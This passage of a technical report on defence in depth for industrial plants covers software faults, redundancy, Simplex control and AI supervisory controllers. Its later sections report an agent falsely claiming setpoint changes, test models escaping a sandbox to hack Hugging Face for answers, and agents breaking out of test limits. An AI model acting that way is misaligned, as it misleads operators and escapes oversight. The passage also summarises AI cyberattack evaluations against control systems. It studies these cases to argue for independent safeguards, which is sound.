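AECL's new circuit relied on the second premise. Whatever the software fault, the overdose had to come through the beam, and a circuit can measure the radiation in one pulse. The original machine also measured the dose, but the concentrated beam overwhelmed its sensors, which then indicated a low dose. The sensor therefore has to be able to measure the levels reached during an accident. A pressure sensor whose scale ends just above the normal range would have the same defect.

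Leveson has become a critic of safety methods that concentrate on failures. She told the trade magazine *Control* that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of the way components interact. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety* (2018), she treats safety as a problem of control instead of reliability. The designer identifies the constraints that keep a system safe, then makes sure that something enforces each one.

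Control's *Lessons from Texas City* reports her example of a chemical reactor in which water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst is added. A program that adds the catalyst before opening the water valve can cause an accident even if every valve, pump and sensor works perfectly. An engineer who lists the ways each part might fail could miss this hazard.

A defender of cutoffs can answer that the reactor still has to get hot before it bursts, so a temperature cutoff would respond whatever the order of the valves. This reply is only partly convincing for a reactor, because the catalyst is already inside and closing its valve does not stop the reaction. It is much more convincing for a boiler or a chiller, whose dangerous energy comes from outside. When the gas valve closes or the compressor stops, the temperature or pressure soon stops rising.

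Leveson's criticism does apply to this equipment in cases like the burst coil in Ryan's building, where the freeze thermostat worked as built and the coil still froze. A designer who had started from the constraint that freezing air must never blow over a coil full of water would have looked for every way that could happen, and would probably have noticed the intake fan. Leveson's method is therefore useful for deciding what a cutoff should do, and the cutoff is one way to enforce the constraint.

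Leveson (2004) acknowledges in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the older models, which trace an accident through a chain of events, work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. A single refrigeration circuit is close to this kind of system, but a hospital's ventilation is more complex because air that protects one room may endanger the next. The second premise also covers only physical damage, so a building that has lost its heating needs the other remedies described earlier.

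### Why a simple device is easier to test

An engineer can show in a day or so that a type of pressure switch fails less than once in a hundred demands. If about 300 trials in a row succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that limit. The trials should include old switches as well as new ones, because the performance of a new spring is little evidence of how a corroded one will perform.

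Leveson recalls that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively, so they found the design errors before the equipment went into use, and wear was the remaining cause of failure. A plain pressure switch has one input and two positions, and its response depends almost entirely on the present pressure. But a controller's response may also depend on a setpoint from last week, a timer and a message that arrived a moment ago, so there are soon too many combinations to test in a laboratory.

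The amount of testing needed to show that a device is reliable depends on how often it has to respond, as well as on how simple it is. Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing is for a program that receives ten inputs a second, with each test taking a tenth of a second. If the program received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would support the same one-in-a-billion figure. A high-pressure cutoff might have to act once a year, so a few hundred trials would represent centuries of service.

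Butler and Finelli doubt that many real programs benefit from this. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and the tester also has to work out whether each answer is correct. Checking a pressure switch's answer is trivial, because the contacts either opened at the set pressure or did not. The same can be true of a fixed-function firmware cutoff, if it stores nothing that could affect its next answer.

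### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a form of redundancy for software. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three moderately reliable programs could make a highly reliable system.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification and were told not to discuss it. The program examined simulated radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random trials. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their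 answers with those of another version that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

How useful one version would have been as a backup for another varied between pairs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a certain California program failed on all the same inputs. That California program was right 99.9% of the time overall, but it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one. Another California program failed 260 times, but never on an input where any of the nine Virginia programs failed. An owner who bought two versions could not easily tell beforehand which sort of pair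 they were getting.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

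The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs and that it does not make N-version programming worthless. Some of the method's supporters criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the finding, and that no practical experiment could prove that versions of a very reliable program fail independently. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure.

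According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made code so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program. This removes the old objection that several versions cost too much, but the versions may still contain the same mistakes.

The experiment supports using a different kind of device rather than a second program, because a second program has to solve the same problem as the first, including its difficult parts. A pressure switch has a much simpler task, since it does not have to calculate how many fans to run or when to unload the compressor. Its own weaknesses, such as a weakened spring, are unrelated to geometry or rounding. The switch and the program are not perfectly independent, which is why analysts use the beta factor, but there are fewer ways for one mistake to affect both.

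Two programs can still be useful where no simple device would work. Knight and Leveson describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ for too long. The crew can then land safely using backup procedures. Swedish railways had a similar arrangement that turned signals red when the outputs of two programs differed. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on, and neither helps when both programs produce the same wrong output.

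### Whether added layers cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen. Adding safety devices also adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear weapons safety, extended this argument to human behaviour. He argued that backups can hide faults from the people who should repair them, and that people who trust the backups may take more risks or leave the checking to somebody else.

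A safety device can start an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* disagrees with Perrow's pessimism but accepts this, and describes the near meltdown of the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium fitted inside the reactor as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. At Natanz, attackers endangered the centrifuges by using valves installed to protect them.

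The paper replies that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also simplify a system, loosen the links between its parts, or choose protections that can do little harm, such as a pressure switch that can only stop the compressor. Perrow's argument has more force against an elaborate digital protection system like the one at Natanz.

The Therac-20 is a good example of a hidden fault. A software error blew fuses several times a week, but the interlocks protected patients so well that nobody asked why, and the error went unrecognised until after the accidents with the newer Therac-25. AECL had meanwhile used some of the same routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality manager's knowledge.

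This is a reason to investigate trips, but only a weak reason to leave out interlocks. Without interlocks, the Therac-20's error would have been discovered when it injured patients. On a chiller, the same reasoning supports counters, lockouts and manual resets, since each makes repeated trips harder to ignore. Owners should also be especially careful when moving an old program to new equipment, because there may be nobody who knows how many of the program's errors the old hardware was correcting.

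Complacency is harder to measure, but the chiller example indicates how much of it would cancel the benefit. With the relief valve alone, the expected frequency of a burst was 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, and the pressure switch reduced it to 0.00001. Suppose the owner trusts the switch and neglects the machine, so that the dangerous condition arises every year instead of every ten:

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year

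The neglected chiller with a switch is still ten times safer than the well-kept one without. The owner would have to become a hundred times more careless to lose the whole benefit. The benefit of a second identical switch is easier to lose, because both switches can fail from the same cause, which limits the improvement to about ninefold. A third identical switch adds so little that even slight overconfidence could outweigh it. Sagan's warning therefore applies most strongly to adding copies of an existing protection.

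The calculation assumes that the owner neglects only the controller and the fans. An owner who no longer cleans the condenser may also have stopped testing the switch and replacing the relief valve, and then all the figures get worse together. In a related example from Leveson and Turner, a Vancouver clinic fitted an extra interlock to its Therac-25. AECL described the interlock as redundant, but the machine's users disagreed. The IAEA guards against this kind of confidence by making a strong safety culture a condition for all five levels, because no equipment can make up for an organisation that neglects every layer.

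## AI systems as supervisory controllers

An AI system that runs a cooling plant usually takes on supervisory control, choosing setpoints for the existing controllers to carry out. In the most common design, each command passes down through four levels:

1. The AI system reads the sensors and proposes a setpoint, for example chilled water at 9°C instead of 7°C.
2. A fixed program compares the proposal with limits that engineers chose beforehand, and refuses anything outside them.
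3. The chiller's controller receives the accepted setpoint and adjusts the compressors to hold it.
4. Hardwired cutoffs stop a compressor if its pressure gets too high, whatever the setpoint.

This design follows from the premises of defence in depth, since the fixed program is far easier to test than the AI system. But the program may accept two setpoints that are harmless separately and damaging together. When it rejects a proposal, the plant also stays on its previous setpoint, which may no longer suit the conditions. The plant therefore needs a backup that can take over from the AI system, as well as a way to reject its commands.

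### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the best-known method of taking over control, his Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers understand fully, and a rule for switching between them.

1. Engineers write down the limits that the equipment must never cross.
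2. They work out the recovery region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the equipment within those limits.
3. The complex controller runs the equipment while it stays inside the recovery region.
4. In each cycle, the switching rule checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the equipment out of the region. If so, the simple controller takes over.
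5. Once the equipment has settled, the complex controller can have another turn.

The switch has to happen some way short of the limit. Suppose that the water cooling a room of servers must stay below 18°C. The complex controller has turned the chillers off to save energy, and the water is warming by 0.5°C a minute. The chillers' minimum-off timers can delay a restart by three minutes, so the water may warm by 1.5°C after the simple controller takes over. If the rule checks the temperature once a minute, it may also react up to 0.5°C late. The simple controller must therefore take over at

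18 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 16°C

With a threshold of 17.5°C, the simple controller would do everything right and still be too late.

Most equipment has several quantities that affect one another, so one threshold is not enough. For equipment that behaves roughly linearly, engineers can list the deviations from normal operation as a vector x and look for a matrix P that defines

V(x) = xᵀPx

V measures how far the equipment is from normal. The engineers choose P so that V always falls while the simple controller is running, and so that every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is within the limits. It is then enough to switch to the simple controller before V exceeds 1. The proof involves only the simple controller, so the complex one can be of any kind, including a neural network.

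Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight controls and a secondary set based on those of the older 747. A cutoff would be useless in flight because the aircraft cannot stop. A simple backup controller also suits server rooms and vaccine stores, where stopping the machine does harm. It avoids much of the trouble that Knight and Leveson found with several versions of one program, because the simple controller does not have to solve the hardest parts of the problem.

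The guarantee depends on accurate sensors, a correct model of the equipment and a final element that responds to commands. The complex controller must also be unable to interfere with the simple one or with the switching rule. If all three run on one computer, a crash or an intruder can disable them together. To prevent this, Bak, Sha and colleagues moved the simple controller and the rule onto a separate chip in 2009.

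*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit to a similar arrangement for process plants. After a fault, language models plan a recovery and try it in a simulation of the plant. A fixed program checks the plan against interlocks and operating limits. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. Vyas and colleagues tested the design only on simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. On a real plant, waiting for a plan would use up part of the safety margin. In the server room, each minute of waiting would lower the switching temperature by another 0.5°C.

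### Google's cooling systems

An early demonstration on real equipment took place in Google's data centres. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind reported that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling there by up to 40%. That system only made recommendations to the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from Google and DeepMind, describes a successor that changed the settings itself.

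Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had little confidence. The chosen action was checked against safety constraints defined by the operators, and the data centre's local control system then checked it again against its own constraints. Operators could end AI control at any time and return the plant to its conventional rules.

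Google reported savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months. Google had kept the system within a narrower range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings. Both checks were software, but they ran in different places, so one crash was unlikely to disable both. Someone could still enter the same wrong limit in each.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live trials at two other facilities of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of its actions. The trials cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. The main difficulties included keeping within the constraints and learning from old records, which cover only the small part of a plant's possible operation that a conventional controller tries. The energy figures come from the developers themselves, and none of the systems used a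 language model.

### Language models in heating and cooling research

Language models bring a new difficulty because they produce plausible text whether or not it is correct. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Of the 15 studies about control, 12 used only simulation, one used past data from a commercial building, and two reported on the same trial in a real office.

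The office trial ran for about seven and a half weeks in two periods and saved 47.9% of the energy when the language model worked alone. The saving is large, but it comes from one office. The label "field study" is also not always reliable. One paper on a hospital's chillers uses it, although its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

None of the 66 studies met the review's standard for routine use, which required sustained operation in real buildings under human oversight. Neubauer and colleagues rated three as near-term and 63 as research only. They say an AI system that does more than advise would need a program that enforces constraints, a hard-coded fallback controller and an independent watchdog on the sensors, and that current prototypes have none of these. Sha's architecture would provide the first two.

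One of the reviewed chiller systems needed about two seconds per decision. That is fast enough to choose setpoints or decide how many chillers to run, but too slow for the fastest control loops, which the local controllers handle anyway.

The review covers only peer-reviewed work up to March 2026. Two groups have since reported using language models to run real equipment through a program that checks the models' commands.

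### An agent on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, gave language models control of setpoints on a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A slowly turning rotor coated with a moisture-absorbing desiccant dries the air. An air-handling unit with a chilled-water coil, electric heaters and a humidifier then adjusts its temperature and humidity. A PLC runs the equipment, and several research groups use the plant daily.

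The language model worked as an agent, which means that it could call programs to read sensors and send commands, then decide what to do next from the results. Every command went through what the researchers call an invariant safety layer, a program that stayed the same in all runs. It checked four things in order:

- whether the agent was allowed to change this setpoint in this run
- whether the value was within the permitted range
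- whether a person had recently given the plant a command
- whether the change was within the plant's limits for automated changes, which cover the value itself, the size of each step, the total change per hour and per run, and the waiting time between changes

If a command passed, the program wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It also logged every command, including those it refused.

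In one task, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber into a band between −24°C and −21°C. It succeeded in all eight runs, within 15 to 21 minutes of its first accepted command. In the other task, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6°C, and it reached the target band in four of six runs. The two unsuccessful runs started with the chamber warmer than usual after other experiments, so Joo and Kim do not know whether the agent could have reached the band. In one of these two runs, the agent issued no command for three hours.

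The agents sent 61 commands to the safety layer, which refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The agent was not allowed to change that setpoint | 15 |
| The total change would have been too large | 9 |
| The step was too large | 1 |

The refused commands, 41% of the total, were not necessarily dangerous. The researchers had told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn the limits from refusals. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The agent was following the plant's own documentation, which gives good advice to adjust that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature, but the advice did not apply to this run.

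The limit on total change allowed the supply-air setpoint to rise by 3°C, and each degree warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2°C. Besides catching mistakes, the limit therefore meant that even an agent trying to overheat the chamber could have warmed it by only about half a degree through that setpoint. It also made the task harder, because the centre of the target band was 0.6°C above the starting temperature. Engineers who set such limits have to weigh a tighter bound on harm against the controller's usefulness.

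The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes. For four of them, it gave values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved, and blamed the plant.

The rate of unsupported factual claims depended on the model. With GLM-5.2, which was used in most runs, 24% to 68% of the claims in each run had no support in the readings and tool results from the turn in which they were made. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings from the plant in every turn, 4% to 19% were unsupported.

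An operator who relied on these reports would have been misled about the state of the plant, as the operators in Lviv were, although in this case there was no attacker. A pressure switch is unaffected by such reports because it measures the refrigerant's pressure directly. People also need a source of information that doesn't depend on the agent, and Joo and Kim recommend treating the safety layer's log, rather than the agent's account, as the record of what happened.

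They also tested how well language models diagnose faults from records of past incidents. In one task, the desiccant unit had stopped twice outside its schedule. Its own automatic control had stopped it, and the tempting mistake was to blame a fault. Across nine tasks, the models avoided the most tempting mistake 60.5% of the time when they had only the names and units of the measurements. A written description of the plant raised this to 80.2%, though the models still made the mistake about one time in five. The improvement is useful because a supervisor that mistakes a protective stop for a fault may try to override it.

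### An agent on a sputtering machine

A sputtering machine uses ionised gas to knock atoms off a block of material and coat a surface with them in a vacuum chamber. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent use one to make mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent used two of Anthropic's Claude models in succession. It wrote a recipe, a list of steps for the machine, and sent it to the control application on a workstation. Smaller controllers moved the mirror and timed the shutter. A PLC ran the vacuum system, and the workstation could read its state but not command it.

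Five mechanisms in the control application limited the agent:

1. The connection for agents works only if the owner's licence includes it.
2. Each agent has a digital key that allows it to read only, to run recipes as well, or to command devices directly too.
3. A setting for the whole installation can lower what every key allows.
4. The application checks each command against the agent's key.
5. Interlocks block certain actions, whether they come from the agent or from an operator's screen.

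The agent's key let it run recipes but not command devices directly. The first two mirrors came out about 20% too thick per pair because the laboratory's record of the carbon source was out of date. After seeing the measurements, the agent corrected its timings, and the next mirror was within 2.26% of the target, inside the 3% limit the researchers had set before the first run. A second correction reduced the error to 0.79%.

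All the recipes for the faulty mirrors had passed every check. On another occasion the machine ran a complete recipe with no mirror in the holder, because it has no sensor to detect one. While preparing instructions for the agent, Penkov also found that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the configuration file. The safety layer could not have detected this error, because it relied on the same file.

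Stopping the machine was more complicated than cutting the current to a contactor coil. Aborting a recipe started a shutdown that took about 30 seconds, and an open message box on the workstation could delay the shutdown until somebody closed the box. When a fault paused the machine, it closed no valves, so gas kept flowing, because nobody had defined a safe state for a pause. During the first run, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but their readings were out of date, so the agent could not detect the problem. A person at the machine noticed and ordered the abort.

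Penkov and colleagues say that nobody tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. They base their description of the five mechanisms on the documentation and source code, and do not claim that the mechanisms would stop a determined attacker. They contrast this with a project on trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields), whose researchers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own filter and found a way round one of its stages. Because Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, the frank list of 16 defects is more valuable, but an outside test is also more desirable.

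### Classifying the checks

The following result shows, for each of the two systems, what has to work, who can change it and by what route. This is the same test used earlier for protections.

| Equipment | Check | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Air-handling plant | List of permitted setpoints | Software |
| | Permitted range of values | Software |
| | Recent command from a person | Software |
| | Limits on step, total change and waiting time | Software |
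| | Reading back the value and logging the command | Software |
| | End of the run after five refusals in a row; return to the original setpoint | Software |
| | Desiccant unit's automatic stops | Software or firmware, depending on whether the owner can change the unit's program |
| Sputtering machine | Licence, key and installation-wide setting | Software |
| | Check of each command against the key | Software |
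| | Interlocks | Software |
| | Check of the recipe before it runs | Software |
| | Alarms and shutdown after an abort | Software |
| | Vacuum system out of the workstation's reach | Software in a separate PLC |

The interlocks on the sputtering machine are implemented in software, though they are easy to mistake for hardware because Penkov and colleagues say that a "hardware thread" enforces them. This thread is the part of the control application that communicates with the equipment, so the interlocks stop working if the application freezes.

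Neither paper describes hardwired cutoffs, but the equipment very probably has some, since a commercial chiller normally comes with a high-pressure switch. An owner who wants to copy either design should look for these cutoffs in the wiring diagram, because they would be the only protections in the plant that still worked if someone took over the computer that does the checking.

The software checks are good protection against an agent that makes honest mistakes, and the 25 refusals on the air-handling plant are direct evidence of this. But the number of checks is a poor measure of their strength. The four checks on that plant run one after another in the same program, so they count as one under the strict rule for independent layers. On the sputtering machine, the interlocks are part of the application that carries out the recipes, so they can't be counted as protection if an error in that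 application starts the accident. The separate PLC is the nearest thing to an independent layer in either system, and it limits only what the workstation can do to the vacuum.

### Guidance and rules

In voluntary joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because these models can produce made-up information and may not be reliable enough. The agencies recommend that every process that uses AI have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners set thresholds for doing so, for example when the AI system performs too poorly. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved, since a problem can grow before operators notice it.

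The agent on the air-handling plant fits this advice fairly well, although no person approved its individual commands. It chose setpoints, a fixed program accepted or rejected them, and the original setpoint returned at the end of each run.

The sputtering agent also decided whether to abort or retry when the machine paused on a fault. It retried in five consecutive runs, and the recipe continued each time. Retrying was the right choice because the fault came from a harmless defect in how the machine accepted its first pressure setting. On a boiler, routinely retrying after a fault would defeat the purpose of manual reset, so the reset button should be on the cutoff itself, where an agent cannot operate it.

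The guidance suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to the detection of unusual patterns as operators gain experience. This seems unwise for the most important limits, because engineers can't test pattern detection as thoroughly as a fixed limit. Pattern detection may well find a failing bearing sooner than a temperature limit would, so it should be used in addition to fixed limits.

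The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which as published applies from 20 January 2027, allows machine learning in safety functions but requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through it. The manufacturer must establish the limits of each safety function in a risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. A large chiller would normally count as machinery, while gas boilers come mainly under separate rules for gas appliances.

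An AI system that only chooses setpoints does not perform a safety function, so it does not need the independent assessment on that ground. But an owner who adds such a system to an existing machine could take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety controls.

The international standards are less settled. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI more fully but contains no binding requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add some. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function, which the boiler with the 90°C limit can illustrate.

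| Level | Relation of the AI to the safety function | Example on the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of it during operation | A model decides when to close the gas valve |
| B | Used only to develop it | A model helps to write the code for the limit |
| C | Outside it, but able to affect it indirectly | A model chooses setpoints and often brings the water close to 90°C |
| D | Outside it, and unable to affect it | A model chooses setpoints within a safe range, and the limit is a separate mechanical switch |

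Bringing an AI system down to level D takes both a separate mechanical switch and a check that keeps the setpoints well away from the limit. Without the check, a model that saves energy by running a chiller with fewer condenser fans may make the high-pressure switch trip once a year instead of once every ten years, even if it never tampers with the switch. As with the neglected chiller, that makes a burst ten times more likely.

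## AI systems that reach or rewrite low-level controls

The agents on the air-handling plant and the sputtering machine used connections they had been given, and a fixed program checked what they sent. That program does not protect against an AI system that breaks into the controllers by another route, and its protection is doubtful if an AI system wrote it. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026.

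### Cooling Tower and later tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models got stuck among the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial controls, so their failures are little evidence of how they would have handled those controls.

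In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this as the first completion by any model. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI's ranges at that time were small and undefended, with nobody watching for intruders. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The test also measured only access to controls, so it did not show whether a pressure switch or relief valve would have limited the damage afterwards.

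In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen published results from a later test on real equipment, in an isolated laboratory that imitates a factory, with working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the AI models met all eight objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls. A person had to approve any physical action first. A Greek report, InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), calls the findings preliminary and says that Booz Allen did not name the two models. Booz Allen sells security services, so independent repetition would be useful.

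Firewalls and separate network zones slowed the models, but the models often found a way around them. In one run, a local-control setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. Neither report specifies whether this setting was a physical switch or a value in the drive's memory. No model could start the motor remotely if a physical switch disconnected the remote signal, but a stored value protects the motor only until someone finds out how to change it.

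During the year, newer models had less trouble with the office computers that had held up earlier ones. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no industrial controls but includes many of the defences that AISI's earlier ranges lacked. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

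AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, on a network nobody was monitoring, and a configuration mistake gave them an easier start than intended. Even so, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks by themselves. He expects that models of similar ability will become available for anyone to download during 2027. If a chiller's controls sit behind an office network, its owner should plan for an intruder getting through that network.

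### Agents that entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be sealed off. Gold (2026) reports in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. The environment was sealed by software, so it had the same weakness as a software interlock.

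Later that month, agents also went beyond the limits of a test at AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that this happened in 10 of the test's 122 runs. OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 incidents, and said that the instructions had identified which networks the agents could attack. In October, India's national cybersecurity agency disclosed that agents under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*, none of the organisations had noticed.

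The reports of these incidents mention no building or industrial controls. In the closest known case, people directed the attack, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government bodies, including a water utility. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* says Claude identified by itself a system that might lead to the water controls. The attackers failed to get in, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that they had reached the controls.

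To damage machinery, an attacker needs to understand how it works as well as gain access to its controls. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed the valve positions in a refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that such damage is rare because few attackers understand machinery well enough to cause it.

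Language models could supply some of that knowledge. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems from information it gave them. It says the best three produced workable plans about 90% of the time. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos did not show that any model could carry out such an attack without human direction.

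### When a model writes the control program

An owner may also ask a model to write the controls. Suppose one model writes the program for the 75°C boiler, its 90°C software limit and the tests for both. The sensor reports degrees Celsius, but the model's code treats the number as Fahrenheit and converts it to Celsius, so the program records 90°C water as 32°C. The program would stop calling for heat only at a sensor reading of 167, and the software limit would trip only at 194. The test makes the same mistake, so it supplies a reading of 194, confirms that the burner stops, and passes.

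One misunderstanding disables the control, the limit and the test, even though they look like three separate pieces of work, so the beta factor for this kind of error is close to 100%. A mechanical limit still stops the burner at 90°C, because it relies on liquid expanding in a bulb and needs no unit conversion. An engineer who checked the display before lighting the boiler might also notice that it showed water at 20°C as −7°C.

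*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a simulated plant in which a model wrote the same misunderstanding into a PLC program and the properties used to check it. The program had to hand a part from a machine to a receiver. Both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm that it had the part before the machine let go, but the receiver could confirm this only after the machine let go. The program passed its checks and then waited forever. The wait did no damage, but a model could misinterpret a flow or flame signal in the same way.

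PLCWorld combines 100 tasks with different conditions to make 473 test cases. GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Among the hard cases that ran, its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of those involving moving machinery and 32% of those involving material handling. These violations included operating without a required interlock.

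A typical mistake was to wait for a fixed time instead of checking that the previous step had worked. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits and raises the lift, so it leaves the part behind if the gripper is slow. A boiler program with the same fault would start the pump, wait ten seconds and light the burner without checking that water was flowing.

Kim and colleagues checked each program's format and its inputs and outputs before running it in the simulation. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed this check, 37% still failed the task or broke a safety rule. Four published methods for generating and verifying PLC code did not consistently improve the results. The researchers have not compared their simulated plant with real equipment, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistake than to how often they would occur with a real boiler.

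Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared generated PLC programs with correct ones after every scan, which is one cycle of reading inputs and setting outputs. Across eight models and several methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Some errors lasted only a scan or two. A test that checked only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs examined more closely. On a compressor, a brief wrong output could still open and reclose the contactor, adding an unnecessary start.

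When models wrote the code directly, 87% of programs were correct for tasks whose reference solution had at most 20 lines, but 49% were correct when it had more than 80. This is another reason to limit a firmware cutoff to one reading, one limit and one output. Even on the shorter tasks, about one program in eight was wrong, so a cutoff written by a model needs the same testing as any other.

Separating the tests from the code helps somewhat. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written without the faulty code caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after it. The programs were ordinary Python, the models were mostly small, and the researchers had chosen hard-to-find faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also finds that tests based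 on a written specification catch more faults but still need a person to check them.

Chen and colleagues had a model write the tests first, in a separate session. Their method then generated several programs, repaired those that did not compile and used the tests to choose one. The share of correct programs rose from 75% to 83%, although some of the gain came from the repairs.

Another remedy is to have several models each write a version of the program and to choose the output by vote. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents as the programmers. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single program to 131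 for a group of three, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

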